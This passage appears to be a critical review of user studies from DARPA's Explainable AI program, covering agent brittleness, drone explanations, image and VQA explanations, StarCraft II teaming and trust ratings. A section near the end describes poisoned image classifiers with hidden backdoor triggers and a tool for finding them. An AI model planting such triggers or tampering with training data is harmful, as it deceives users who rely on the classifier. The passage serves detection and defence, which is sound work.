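Oregon State hypothesized that some agents are hard to explain because of what they have learned. Charles River Analytics, working with researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Brown University, found a more extreme case. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team trained an agent to play Amidar, a 1980s Atari game in which the player travels along the lines of a board, marks them as visited, and avoids enemies.

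The agent played about as well as a person and consistently finished all or most of the first level. It sometimes headed toward an enemy and turned away at the last moment. The team wanted to explain such moves with counterfactuals, which are statements about what the agent would have done if something had been different. An explanation might be that the agent went west to avoid an enemy, and would have kept going straight if the enemy hadn't been there.

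But the explanations made no sense. The agent didn't react consistently to the alternative situations the team posed. After a lot of debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the problem was the agent rather than their software. They ran the game with fewer enemies or none, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to other places. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even though none of these changes should trouble someone who understands the game, and removing the enemies makes it easier.

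The agent had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met but had not learned a general rule for choosing between moves. Druce and colleagues compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so, and who can't say what the character would have done if things had been different because the script doesn't cover that.

An explanation based only on watching an agent can sound right and still lead people to make wrong predictions. "It turned to avoid the enemy" would have sounded right to almost any viewer and might have earned high satisfaction ratings, but it would have led the viewer to expect the agent to avoid enemies elsewhere on the board. Before offering reasons for an agent's behavior, a developer should therefore make small changes to the agent's surroundings and check whether its behavior still makes sense. If it doesn't, the most useful explanation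 is a warning that the agent is reliable only in familiar situations. The team concluded that the agent's actions were "fundamentally unexplainable", but such a warning would still help a user predict failures.

Other training methods reduced the problem but did not remove it. The Amidar agent used DQN, an early algorithm for deep reinforcement learning. In CoinRun, a game with many variants, the researchers compared DQN with PPO2, a newer algorithm. After training on 10,000 variants, PPO2 handled 90% of new ones and DQN 80%. In another experiment, agents had to balance a pole for 500 steps from starting positions that varied more than those in training. A PPO agent succeeded in 92% of trials and a DQN agent in 82%.

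The team also tried MuZero, a model-based algorithm from DeepMind, on the pole-balancing task. It was the best of the three at keeping the pole up over spans of up to 50 steps, the furthest ahead the team let it plan, but it came second over the full 500. This gives Oregon State's hypothesis some support, since an agent that plans ahead may behave more consistently and be easier to explain. But MuZero needed too much computing power for the team to run it on Amidar or StarCraft II. These comparisons were made during the program and are weak evidence of how well later agents generalize.

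Even if an agent follows a rule, someone has to choose which counterfactual to show, because many different changes to a situation can alter a decision. Druce and colleagues borrowed an example from philosophy in which some flowers die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have survived if the gardener had watered them, and also if the Queen of England had, but people consider only the one about the gardener a sensible explanation. The team didn't find a general way for a computer to make that distinction.

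### Choosing the better drone

The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) led a team that tested explanations on a task closer to military work. Its system, COGLE, simulated drones that deliver supplies to field units in the mountains. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes a study in which users had to decide which of two AI-controlled drones was better for a mission. The answer depended on the terrain, the flight plan and the aims of the mission.

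COGLE gave three types of explanation. "What" explanations compared in words what each drone did on a mission. "Why" explanations traced the difference to the drones' abilities, which the researchers had determined by experimenting with altered missions. "Where" explanations marked risks on a map. Users received the explanations after making their choice, and the researchers tested whether this feedback taught them to choose better on their own.

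Explanations had only a small effect on how well participants predicted what the AI pilots would do. Participants didn't learn to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did.

Stefik and colleagues thought the task was the wrong one for explanations to help with. Planning a drone flight is a combinatorial problem, with many small interacting choices and an enormous number of possible plans. A user who hears why one drone did better over one mountain pass may learn little about the next. The team suggested giving the explanation before the decision instead. The user could then check the AI's reasons for that mission and decide whether to accept them, without having to master flight planning.

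This reading is reasonable and also fits the 4-Towers results, where users had to apply explanations of past moves to new maps. But it was proposed after the study, and the small effect has other possible causes, such as unclear explanations or too little practice. The proposal also changes the question, because a user who makes good decisions with an explanation on the screen may still be unable to predict which missions a drone will fail.

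### Teaching by example

The Rutgers team explained image classifiers, AI systems that sort pictures into categories. It began with what people expect of an AI they know nothing about. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) found that people mostly expect it to give the answer they would give themselves, a tendency the researchers called belief projection. Some participants in Charles River's later StarCraft II study did something similar when they described an agent as "scared of the big enemies".

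Rutgers's remedy treats explanation as teaching. A teacher who wants a student to reach a conclusion picks examples that will lead the student there. Bayesian teaching does this with a computer model of the student. Suppose the AI has labeled a photograph "flagpole" although it shows a barn. The software tries out different sets of pictures from the AI's training data. For each set, it calculates how likely a student who had seen only those pictures would be to give the AI's answer. The better a set does, the more likely the software is to show it:

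*P(examples | AI's answer, photograph) ∝ P(student gives AI's answer | photograph, examples)*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The same logic works for parts of a picture. If the software treats single pixels as the examples, it produces a saliency map, and the calculation is the same as in RISE, the method from Boston University.

In the experiment, 631 people each saw about 150 photographs. For each one, they predicted which of two categories the AI had chosen, without finding out whether they were right. The researchers assigned people to 15 conditions with different combinations of examples, saliency maps and labels. The main comparison was between 66 people who saw well-chosen examples with saliency maps and 76 who saw only the photograph and the two category names.

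| Correct predictions | No explanation | Examples and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the AI was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The explanations raised the overall accuracy of people's predictions by about 5 percentage points. People became better at predicting the AI's errors but somewhat worse at predicting its correct answers. All three differences were statistically significant.

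The overall gain depends on how often the AI was wrong. The researchers chose the photographs so that it was wrong on two thirds of them, a far higher error rate than anyone would want in an AI they used. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time, the figures in the table imply that they would predict about 75% of its answers without explanations and 72% with them. Explanations would lower people's overall accuracy at predicting the AI whenever it was right more than about 64% of the time. They might still be worthwhile, since an unforeseen error can do far more harm than needless suspicion.

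Some of the improvement also came from people becoming more suspicious of the AI overall. Without explanations, they expected a correct answer in 85% of the cases where the AI was right and 67% of the cases where it was wrong, a gap of 18 points. With explanations, the figures were 79% and 56%, a gap of 23 points. People got better at telling the two kinds of case apart by only about 5 points, and most of the change was that they expected errors more often in both.

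Data from all 15 conditions suggest that saliency maps helped people foresee the AI's errors, especially with familiar objects. In a photograph of a barn, for example, the map showed that the AI was relying more on a weathervane than on the building. Examples seemed to help when the AI was right, mainly with unfamiliar categories such as two similar breeds of terrier, but they had to be well chosen. Across all conditions, people who saw examples did no better than people who saw none, because half of the groups with examples saw pictures that the software had not selected as helpful.

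### Radiologists and collapsed lungs

The team then tested the method on an AI that checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in *Explaining pneumothorax diagnoses with Bayesian Teaching* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021). The participants were seven radiology residents and one medical student. Each first diagnosed an X-ray. They then saw four of the AI's past diagnoses, two correct and two incorrect, along with saliency maps, and predicted how the AI would diagnose their X-ray.

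The radiologists correctly predicted an average of 6 of the AI's 8 answers, and none of them got fewer than 5. The AI was wrong on half of the X-rays, so someone who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and expected the AI to agree would have scored 4. Turek included this work in his 2021 slides and commented that radiologists could predict the algorithm better than the condition.

The radiologists predicted well, but the study had no group that made predictions without explanations. A simpler reason for their success is that they saw the AI's saliency map of each X-ray before predicting the AI's diagnosis. The map showed the probability the AI assigned to a collapsed lung at each point. The AI made its diagnosis by checking whether enough points had a high probability, so a bright patch nearly revealed the answer. The participants also learned after each prediction whether it was correct. The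 result shows that radiologists can read such a map, but not whether the examples taught them anything about the AI.

A second part of the study compared explanations with and without examples. This time participants saw the AI's answer and decided whether they would certify the AI for similar X-rays. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. The examples made no reliable difference. In 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications, participants said they agreed with the AI, so they had probably misread the X-ray themselves, which an explanation of the AI's reasoning can't easily correct. Folke and colleagues described their sample as modest and planned to recruit more specialists.

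### When will a VQA system be right?

Studies of visual question answering disagreed most directly. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) found no benefit from explanations. The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Facebook, thanked DARPA as one of several funders but didn't mention the XAI program, so their study should be treated as related work rather than as one of the program's own experiments.

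Researchers recruited 280 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw 100 images, all paired with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What color is the umbrella?". Some workers predicted whether the AI would answer correctly, and others had the harder task of predicting its exact answer. The first 50 images were for practice, and some workers learned after each one whether they had been right. Some also saw an explanation, which was either a chart of the AI's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves, or one of two kinds of map showing which parts of the image mattered.

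Practice with feedback raised people's accuracy at predicting whether the AI would be right from 63% to about 76%, and at predicting its exact answer from 21% to 51%. People learned the AI's habits. For example, it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and it often gave the main color of the whole image when asked about one small object.

Explanations made no significant difference on either task, with or without feedback. The study could have missed a small effect because its 280 workers were divided among two tasks and many conditions. The setting also favored feedback, because repeating one question 100 times makes patterns in an AI's answers easy to spot.

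Another result from the study suggests that the confidence charts failed because they left out most of the useful warnings in the AI's outputs. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the AI's errors from its confidence in all 1,000 possible answers, and the network's predictions were right 81% of the time. When the network had confidence scores for only the top five answers, the same number shown to the workers, its accuracy fell to 61%, barely better than the 58% from always predicting that the AI would be right.

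In an experiment funded by the XAI program, SRI International and the University of California San Diego found that explanations helped people predict whether an AI would answer questions about images correctly. Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, divided 90 people into six groups of 15 and showed them an image and a question before each prediction. The questions varied but excluded yes-or-no and counting questions. One group saw no explanations. Other groups saw attention maps, which highlight where the AI looked, or written descriptions and diagrams of the objects in the scene. One group could redraw the attention map and watch the answer change, and one group saw every type of explanation.

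All the groups that received explanations predicted more accurately overall than the group without them. The gain was statistically significant when the AI was wrong (*p* < 0.0001) but not when it was right (*p* = 0.061). The analysis seems to have treated the 10,513 predictions as independent. Predictions by the same person tend to be similar, so these figures understate the uncertainty.

The explanation groups also had less practice. Everyone had an hour, in which people without explanations answered about 275 questions each and people who saw all types of explanation answered about 56. The explanations may therefore be somewhat better than they appear in this comparison. But they take up a busy user's time, and Chandrasekaran's results suggest that practice is a good use of that time.

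People who rated an explanation as more helpful predicted better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. People who could redraw the attention map were more confident than the other groups but less accurate. The group that saw every type of explanation did no better than groups that saw fewer, and in interviews its members complained of too much information and of explanations that contradicted each other. The descriptions and diagrams came partly from labels that people had written for the images, so they could mention things that the AI had never recognized.

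Members of the same team next tested whether people could learn which types of question an AI answers well, which is knowledge of the whole system rather than of single answers. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020), participants watched an AI answer 100 questions in blocks of four. Each block had one question about an action, one about an object, one about an attribute such as color, and one about how many of something there were. After each block, participants ranked the four types by how well the AI seemed to handle them. Everyone saw the AI's top answers and its confidence, and half also saw attention maps.

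The researchers tested two AI systems, with 10 people in each group, and calculated how closely the rankings matched the AI's real accuracy. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match. For the older system, the correlation at the end was 0.76 without maps and 0.81 with them, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). For the newer system, it was 0.61 without maps and 0.92 with them.

The newer system's better maps may explain the gain, since they covered whole objects while the older system's were scattered. But the newer system's group without maps also did unusually badly, which made the gain look larger. With 10 people, a few poor guessers can have that effect. The ranking was also fairly easy, since both systems were best at actions and worst at counting, and the older one got fewer than half of its counting questions right.

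### Where prediction improved

Turek's list of lessons from the program includes the claim that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong. The image studies partly support it. In both Rutgers's large experiment and SRI's, people foresaw more errors when they had an explanation of the case at hand. But in the Rutgers experiment they also raised more false alarms, and in SRI's, the explanations that people liked best misled them about errors. Chandrasekaran's workers, who saw similar attention maps, didn't foresee errors any better.

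Prediction improved least where people had to apply past explanations to new decisions. COGLE's users predicted slightly better, while the 4-Towers players predicted some decisions better and others worse, even though their descriptions of the agent improved. This is a problem for DARPA's intended use of autonomous systems, in which a drone operator would have to use explanations of past flights to predict what the drone would do on its next mission.

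## Did explanations help people do their tasks better?

A user who understands an AI better may still do no better at the job. Studies that scored people on a task tested whether explanations improved performance, the last step in the program's chain of effects. In his 2021 slides, Turek listed lessons from the program's user studies, and some of them concern when explanations help. The task has to be difficult enough for an explanation to help, explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and the effort of interpreting them can hold users back. Charles River Analytics deliberately gave people a difficult task and an unreliable AI in its final experiment.

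### Defending a base with an unreliable AI

Participants defended a base in a small custom game inside StarCraft II. They had two groups of five marines, and enemies called roaches appeared three at a time around the edges of the map. A player could control both groups or hand one to an AI. At the end of each wave, players earned 20 points for each surviving marine and 1 point for each of the supply depot's remaining health points, up to 100. A perfect wave was worth 300 points.

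Druce and colleagues wanted a task that would be hard to do alone because people had to divide their attention. They also wanted players to have a reason to learn about the AI, so they designed it to fail in about a third of the waves. In certain situations it stopped attacking and just moved toward the enemy. One version failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who knew this could keep control of both groups in such a wave, or lure the enemy somewhere else.

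After they finished playing, players watched a replay with a timeline of the AI's actions and could select any action for an explanation of what had led to it. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a page in an online collection of explainable-AI software, gives the example that the AI would have moved to a different location if there had been more than two enemies in the top half. A separate causal model generated these explanations. It was trained on several hundred episodes of the AI's play and was over 99% accurate on data not used in its training.

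The researchers recorded each player's score and mental model when they played alone, with the AI before any explanation, and with the AI after the explanations. Druce and colleagues reported that mental models and scores both improved after the explanations, and found no evidence of a significant improvement without them. Players became better at choosing when to use the AI and learned to work around its weaknesses, for example by positioning their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter.

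The size of the gain is unclear. Druce and colleagues charted the scores but did not give them or the number of participants in the text, and referred readers elsewhere for the full findings. The team's next paper, *Demonstration of an Explainable AI System Performing Human-Machine Teaming* (Moody, Druce and Niehaus, 2022), presents the system as a demonstration. *From Tools to Trusted Teammates*, a news article by Charles River Analytics, reports more accurate mental models and higher game scores but gives no figures.

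### The ideas players clung to

The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II, so they were used to commercial game AI, which developers tune to behave as players expect. After seeing the experimental AI fail a few times, several called it "terrible" and were reluctant to use it again. This reluctance was a harmful mistake, because the AI worked in about two thirds of the waves.

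Other players understood an explanation but rejected it, saying it "made no sense" because no human would fail in that way. The explanation, a rule about odd numbers of marines, was correct, but the players were looking for a reason that would make sense for a person. Many also credited the AI with elaborate tactics when it was doing something simple, such as attacking the nearest enemy.

The team needed a fairly elaborate lesson to correct these ideas. An experimenter introduced each part of the display and led a tutorial. Players then repeatedly read explanations aloud and reflected on what they meant before they could explore on their own. Druce and colleagues thought that showing starkly contrasting examples of good and bad play by the AI also helped. An operator who gets the same display without the lesson might learn much less from it.

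### Explanation or practice?

Everyone played their last games after the explanations, when they had also had more practice, so a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice. Practice can matter a lot, as it did for the people who predicted an AI's answers in Chandrasekaran's experiment.

Scores did not clearly rise before the explanations, which makes practice a less likely cause of the later gain but doesn't rule it out. For example, a hypothetical player scores 180 points alone. Practice adds 15 points by the second stage and another 15 by the third, while giving marines to a poorly understood AI lowers the score by 15 points at both stages. The player then scores 180, 180 and 195, so the score rises only after the explanations even though they contributed nothing. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a second group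 that spent the same time watching replays without explanations.

The way players improved is better evidence that the explanations helped. Reading about the AI's failure in the bottom left quarter gives players a reason to lure enemies out of it, which getting better at the game would not. Players could have worked out the pattern by watching the AI fail, but a rule that combines a location with an odd number of marines is hard to guess.

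The planted failures were also unusually easy to explain. Each followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence, whereas the Amidar agent had memorized its moves. Charles River's first attempt at a StarCraft II scenario had limited success because it required a much more sophisticated AI, and people with no background in AI had only about an hour with the explanations. The final study therefore shows what explanations can do when an AI's weaknesses are few and simple enough to learn in that time.

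### After-Action Review for AI

An experimenter guided Charles River's players through the explanations. Oregon State University measured how much this kind of procedure helps when the explanations stay the same.

The US Army devised after-action reviews in the 1970s so that soldiers could go over a training exercise and learn from it. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, cited a review of 61 studies that found benefits from the method in human teams. After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) applies it to an AI agent's decisions. A facilitator runs the session and one or more assessors judge the agent, in seven steps:

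1. The facilitator describes the domain, such as the rules of a game.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The facilitator goes over what should happen at the next decision. In Oregon State's studies, the assessor wrote down a prediction.
4. The assessor describes what the agent did.
5. The assessor describes why it happened.
6. The assessor records what they learned from this decision, such as a change the agent should make.
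7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for every decision under review, the assessor writes down what they learned overall.

In earlier trials by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said the procedure helped them organize their thoughts and think logically about the agent. These comments did not show that participants judged the agent better, so the team ran a controlled experiment.

Khanna and colleagues recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken an AI course, and randomly assigned some of them to use AAR/AI. All the participants watched the team's model-based StarCraft II agent lose a game. They paused at two decisions to look for problems in the agent's reasoning, much as someone would when testing an agent before others rely on it.

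The agent had ten known bugs, five at each decision. The researchers had searched its predictions for outcomes that the game's rules make impossible. In one case, the agent predicted two new soldiers from a building that can produce only one per round. In another, it gave one purchase a better than 99% chance of winning and a very similar purchase a 0.1% chance. The bugs had arisen naturally during training, but the researchers exaggerated some that people in trial runs had rarely noticed.

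Both groups saw the same explanation, the agent's tree of possible futures, and both predicted the agent's move beforehand and described it afterward. The AAR/AI group also had to say why the agent had acted as it did and what they would change. They worked through the tree one row at a time and could label the problems they found, while the other group searched however they liked.

| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
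|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten bugs found) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (bugs found as a share of problems reported) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The differences in reports and recall were highly significant (*p* < 0.0001), and the difference in precision was just significant (*p* = 0.046). Each of the ten bugs was found by more people in the AAR/AI group than in the other group. Khanna and colleagues wrote that AAR/AI users were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of probabilities. Based on recall, AAR/AI users found about three times as many bugs as the other group.

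AAR/AI users found about 2.3 of the ten bugs on average, and the others found 0.8. They made about seven more reports per person to find those 1.5 extra bugs. Someone would have to check all those reports, but they were probably more useful than the precision figures suggest. Precision fell when a person reported the same bug twice. The researchers had also told participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem," and some people marked a spot and then labeled it as fine.

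### Same explanation, different result

Both groups had the same explanation, so its content can't account for the difference. The group without AAR/AI missed about 92% of the bugs, even though the display contained the evidence for every one. An agency that judged this display only by its content, or only by how well untrained users did with it, would misjudge what users could achieve with it. A good result with AAR/AI also doesn't mean that the display will work without it.

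The experiment does not show how much the explanations helped, because every participant had them. It also does not show which part of AAR/AI mattered. Both groups predicted the agent's move first, which Dodge and colleagues had suggested keeps people from passively accepting what it does, so the benefit must have come from something else, such as the extra questions or the row-by-row search. People whose labels used ideas from AI, arithmetic or the game tended to find more bugs, with correlations of about 0.5, though people who understood the task better may also have written better labels.

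The AAR/AI group spent significantly longer on both decisions, and the extra time may also explain some of their advantage. The groups did not differ significantly on a workload questionnaire, but 14 of the 65 people did not fill it in.

Alan Fern, a member of the team, said in AIhub's *pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) that the result impressed DARPA, which extended the team's funding for another year.

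### An AI that is sometimes wrong

If an AI is always right, users do best by following it, and an explanation can only hinder them. The benefit of an explanation depends on how many errors it reveals and how many right answers it makes users doubt.

Take a task with two possible answers. Write *e* for the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. Explanations lead users to catch an extra share *c* of its errors, but also to reject an extra share *r* of its right answers. The change in the user's score is then:

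*change = e × c − (1 − e) × r*

A gain measured with a deliberately unreliable AI may shrink or reverse with a more accurate one. Suppose explanations help users catch 30 more of every 100 AI errors but also make them reject 5 more of every 100 correct answers. If the AI is wrong a third of the time, as in Charles River's study, the user's score rises by almost 7 percentage points. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the score falls by more than 4 points. The explanations lower the score whenever the AI is wrong less than one time in seven.

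In *Can You Explain That?*, Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) described a guessing game that SRI International used to test explanations. The AI secretly picked one of five similar photographs, and the player tried to work out which one by asking it questions, such as how many people the photograph showed. Players started with 10 points, lost one for each question, and got nothing if they chose the wrong photograph. The AI often misread the picture, so players had to decide which answers to believe.

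The explanations were attention maps and the AI's answers to five related questions. Some players saw both. If the AI says that a picture shows a skateboarder but also says that nobody in it is outdoors or moving, the player has reason to be suspicious. The 69 players, recruited on Mechanical Turk, played 1,469 games. A control group never saw explanations, and the other players alternated between five games without explanations and five with them.

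| Explanation | Games won without it | Games won with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 64.9% | 66.7% |
| Answers to related questions | 64.5% | 71.5% |
| Both | 63.3% | 69.0% |
| All three groups | 64.3% | 69.3% |

The overall gain here is 5 percentage points. Ray and colleagues reported a gain of about 8 points (*p* = 0.0015), but they measured it against the players' first five games and included the control group. The smaller figure is fairer because it compares the same people and includes games they played without explanations after some practice. The games with explanations still came slightly later on average, but that probably made little difference, because the control group did not reliably improve with experience.

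Attention maps alone produced no significant gain, which agrees with Chandrasekaran's finding that such maps didn't help people predict an AI's answers. Answers to related questions helped more, and Ray and colleagues suggested that this is because text is easier to take in than a heat map and consistent answers are a slightly better sign that the AI is right.

The game also supports the idea that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. Without explanations, players won less often as the AI's answers got worse. In games where most answers were wrong, players did significantly better if they had seen at least one good explanation (*p* = 0.013). Ray and colleagues thought the explanations alerted players to doubtful answers and prompted them to ask follow-up questions. In one game, the obvious choice was a photograph with a prominent toilet. The explanations showed that the AI might also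 have seen a toilet in another photograph, of a bathroom with a sink and a bathtub. The player asked about a sink and chose correctly.

However, that comparison selects games in which the explanation turned out to be good, and real users can't choose to get only good explanations. Judges who did not play the game rated the explanations for correctness. When explanations were wrong, players won less often than they did with no explanation, perhaps because they stopped believing correct answers. Correct explanations alone were not enough to raise the win rate. An AI that misreads an image may well explain it badly too, so its explanations may mislead users when they most need help.

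### A task that is hard enough

Ray and colleagues measured how similar the five photographs in each game were. Without explanations, players mostly won the easier games and lost the harder ones. With explanations, the games they won were about as hard as the ones they lost. This fits the claim that explanations are most useful on difficult tasks.

Kitware, a software company, tested this on a larger scale with DARPA funding. In *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval*, Vasu, Hu and colleagues asked 476 Mechanical Turk workers to search an archive of about 123,000 photographs for objects such as forks or umbrellas. Each worker started from an example picture and marked the results as right or wrong, and the system used this feedback to improve its ranking. Everyone did one search with saliency maps, which highlighted the parts of each result that the system had matched to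 the example, and one without. The two searches were for different objects and in random order. If a photograph contained a fork but the system had matched the tablecloth, the maps let the user see that this result would make poor feedback.

For objects that usually appear in cluttered scenes, such as forks and wine glasses, people found an average of 18.9 pictures when they had the maps and 17.7 when they didn't. After adjusting for the mix of searches, Vasu and colleagues put the gain at 6.5%. The maps made practically no difference for objects in less cluttered scenes, such as oranges and laptops, which are easier to spot without help.

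This pattern fits the claim, but the evidence is weak. The gain in cluttered scenes had a *p* value of 0.09, which counted as significant only because the team set its threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. The researchers picked the 24 object types after a pilot study suggested where explanations would help more. They also seem to have divided the types into cluttered and uncluttered after noticing the pattern in their results.

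A task can also be too hard. COGLE's users could not learn from explanations of past flights how to weigh all the factors in a drone mission, and Charles River had to simplify its first StarCraft II scenario. Explanations seem most likely to help when users can check them case by case, or when the task is too hard for users alone but the AI's weaknesses are simple enough to learn.

### An explanation that is cheap enough to read

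In cluttered scenes, people in Kitware's study took about a third longer per search with the maps (589 seconds instead of 441). They found more pictures per search but fewer per minute, roughly 1.9 instead of 2.4. An analyst with a fixed shift and an archive too large to finish would therefore find fewer pictures with the maps. The maps might still be worth using if missing a picture is serious, but the study did not test whether people without them would also have found more pictures by searching for another two and a half minutes.

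Linder and colleagues at Texas A&M found a similar drawback in *How level of explanation detail affects human performance in interpretable intelligent systems* (2021). They varied how much explanation an AI system gave when assessing whether news statements were true. Participants used the system to judge statements and also learned to predict its output. More detailed explanations improved people's understanding of the AI but took more time and attention to process. A fact checker with a long list of claims might reasonably prefer less detailed ones.

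Users' choices and stated preferences are uncertain evidence of whether an explanation is worth using. In another version of SRI's game, about 60 people played in six teams for cash prizes and could buy explanations for two points each. They bought at least one in 61% of games in the first half of play and 91% in the second. They won 47% of the games in which they used explanations and 28% of the others. This is weaker evidence than the controlled version provided, because the players chose when to buy explanations, and more motivated or patient players may have bought more. In Kitware's survey, 58% of answers favored doing the task with saliency maps, but in response to the opposite statement, 60% favored doing it without them.

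Time matters less when each decision is rare and important. Carnegie Mellon University worked on image classifiers that an attacker has tampered with by altering the training data. Such a classifier works normally until a particular small patch, called a trigger, appears in a picture, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose.

*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) presents a tool that helps a person find such triggers. The tool first makes the classifier less sensitive to random noise, then alters pictures until the classifier changes its answer. If someone has tampered with the classifier, the altered pictures tend to contain conspicuous patches of color that resemble the trigger. The user copies a patch onto other pictures and checks whether the classifier gets those wrong too. Unlike most of the explanations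 in these studies, this one lets the user test a suspicion directly. Sun and colleagues argued that this takes little time compared with training and operating a classifier.

Turek's slides state that a person with this tool outperformed the automated detection systems of September 2020, but give no figures. Sun and colleagues' user study compared the tool with other explanation methods, so it doesn't support that claim. Work on automated detection also continued in TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) has chapters on detecting tampering by examining a network's connection strengths and by reconstructing the trigger, so the 2020 comparison is weak evidence of how a person with the tool would fare against current detectors.

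## Did explanations help people trust the AI only when it deserved it?

Explanations can raise users' scores without helping them judge when to trust the AI. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that just makes people follow the AI more often will improve their results. DARPA wanted appropriate reliance, which also requires overriding the AI when it is wrong.

Some of the program's trust results don't test whether explanations helped people trust the AI only when it deserved it. One of the program's lessons, according to Turek, was that users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions over ones that don't, but users might like explanations from an unreliable AI just as much. Studies at UCLA and UC Berkeley found that people gave an AI higher trust ratings after seeing its explanations or watching it take advice. In both studies the AI sometimes failed, but participants never had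 to decide whether to rely on it.

Teams led by the University of Texas at Dallas and Texas A&M recorded what people did with an AI's answers. Their clearest finding is that poor explanations can make people trust a fairly accurate AI too little. None of these studies separately reported how often people followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether people relied on it appropriately.

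### Higher ratings for a robot that sometimes fails

UCLA's team taught a robot to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps that a person has to push or pinch while twisting. The robot learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove that recorded their hand positions and the forces they applied. It chose its actions with two models. A planner had learned which sequences of actions open a bottle, such as grasp, push, twist and pull. A force model picked the next action from the gripper's sensor readings. The robot succeeded most often when it combined the two.

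In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) tested which explanations made people trust this robot. They randomly assigned 150 people to five groups and showed everyone two videos, one of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing to open the same bottle. Four of the groups also saw explanations, a different one for each group: the planner's steps as the robot worked, the forces on the gripper, both, or a written summary at the end.

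People then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Afterward they watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted each next action from a list of eight. Edmonds and colleagues published these averages:

| Explanation | Trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Written summary | 70.1 | 59% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54% |
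| Planned steps | 81.9 | 64% |
| Planned steps and forces | 82.6 | 64% |

People who saw the planned steps rated their trust significantly higher than people who saw no explanation, whether they also saw the forces (*p* = 0.019) or not (*p* = 0.027). The researchers don't seem to have adjusted these *p* values for multiple comparisons, and five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons. The evidence for the improvement in predictions is stronger (*p* = 0.002 and 0.004).

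All five groups saw the robot succeed once and fail once, so the extra 10 or 11 points of trust came from the explanations, not better performance. Whether the robot deserved that extra trust depends on how often it opens bottles. The team measured the robot's success rate over 31 attempts at each bottle but didn't compare people's ratings with those rates.

The study also tested a robot at only one level of ability. A much worse robot could display an equally sensible list of steps. The researchers could have tested whether explanations help people place their trust well by showing some people a good robot and others a bad one. Useful explanations would have widened the gap between the two robots' ratings.

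Edmonds and colleagues treated the predictions as a second measure of trust, reasoning that people trust a machine more when its behavior is more predictable. But a person might correctly predict that the robot will pull on a cap it hasn't unlocked, and trust it less for that reason. People who read the written summary predicted the robot's actions significantly better than people without explanations (*p* = 0.036) but did not trust it more.

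The explanations that raised trust also revealed little about the robot's ability to open the hardest bottles. The force model mattered most for a bottle with a complicated lock, yet showing people the forces did not significantly raise their trust. Edmonds and colleagues suggested that watching the planned steps makes people feel that the robot is deciding rationally. They might then expect it to open a difficult bottle because its plan looks sensible, when success depends on how it handles the forces.

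### Higher ratings for a car that takes advice

Turek's slides also state that advisability, a system's ability to change its behavior in response to a user's advice, improves trust "significantly beyond explanations alone". The claim comes from UC Berkeley's work on self-driving cars.

In *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (2020), Kim, Moon and colleagues trained driving software on dashboard videos that people had annotated with descriptions of what the driver did and why. The software writes a short observation about the scene, such as "the light is red", converts it into a command, such as "the car is stopped", and uses the command to plan the next three seconds of driving. If the software misses something, a person can supply the observation instead.

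In a driving simulator, the car failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at stop markings on the road. Kim and colleagues reported that it failed less often when it received the advice "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign".

They then recruited 20 people online to judge the car. Ten saw only its driving. The other ten also saw written explanations, maps of where the software was looking, and how the car drove before and after receiving advice. Everyone rated their trust in the car from 1 to 5. Ratings were slightly higher with explanations than without, and higher still with advice. Kim and colleagues called the second increase significant but didn't report a statistical test.

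Even if the increase was real, it may have had little to do with the car's ability to take advice. The advice made the car drive better, so people saw it run a red light and later saw it stop. Their trust might have risen as much if an engineer had fixed the fault. The study needed another group that saw the same improvement without learning that advice had caused it. The questionnaire also asked people why the car had failed before it asked how much they trusted it, which would have drawn attention to the failures that the advice corrected.

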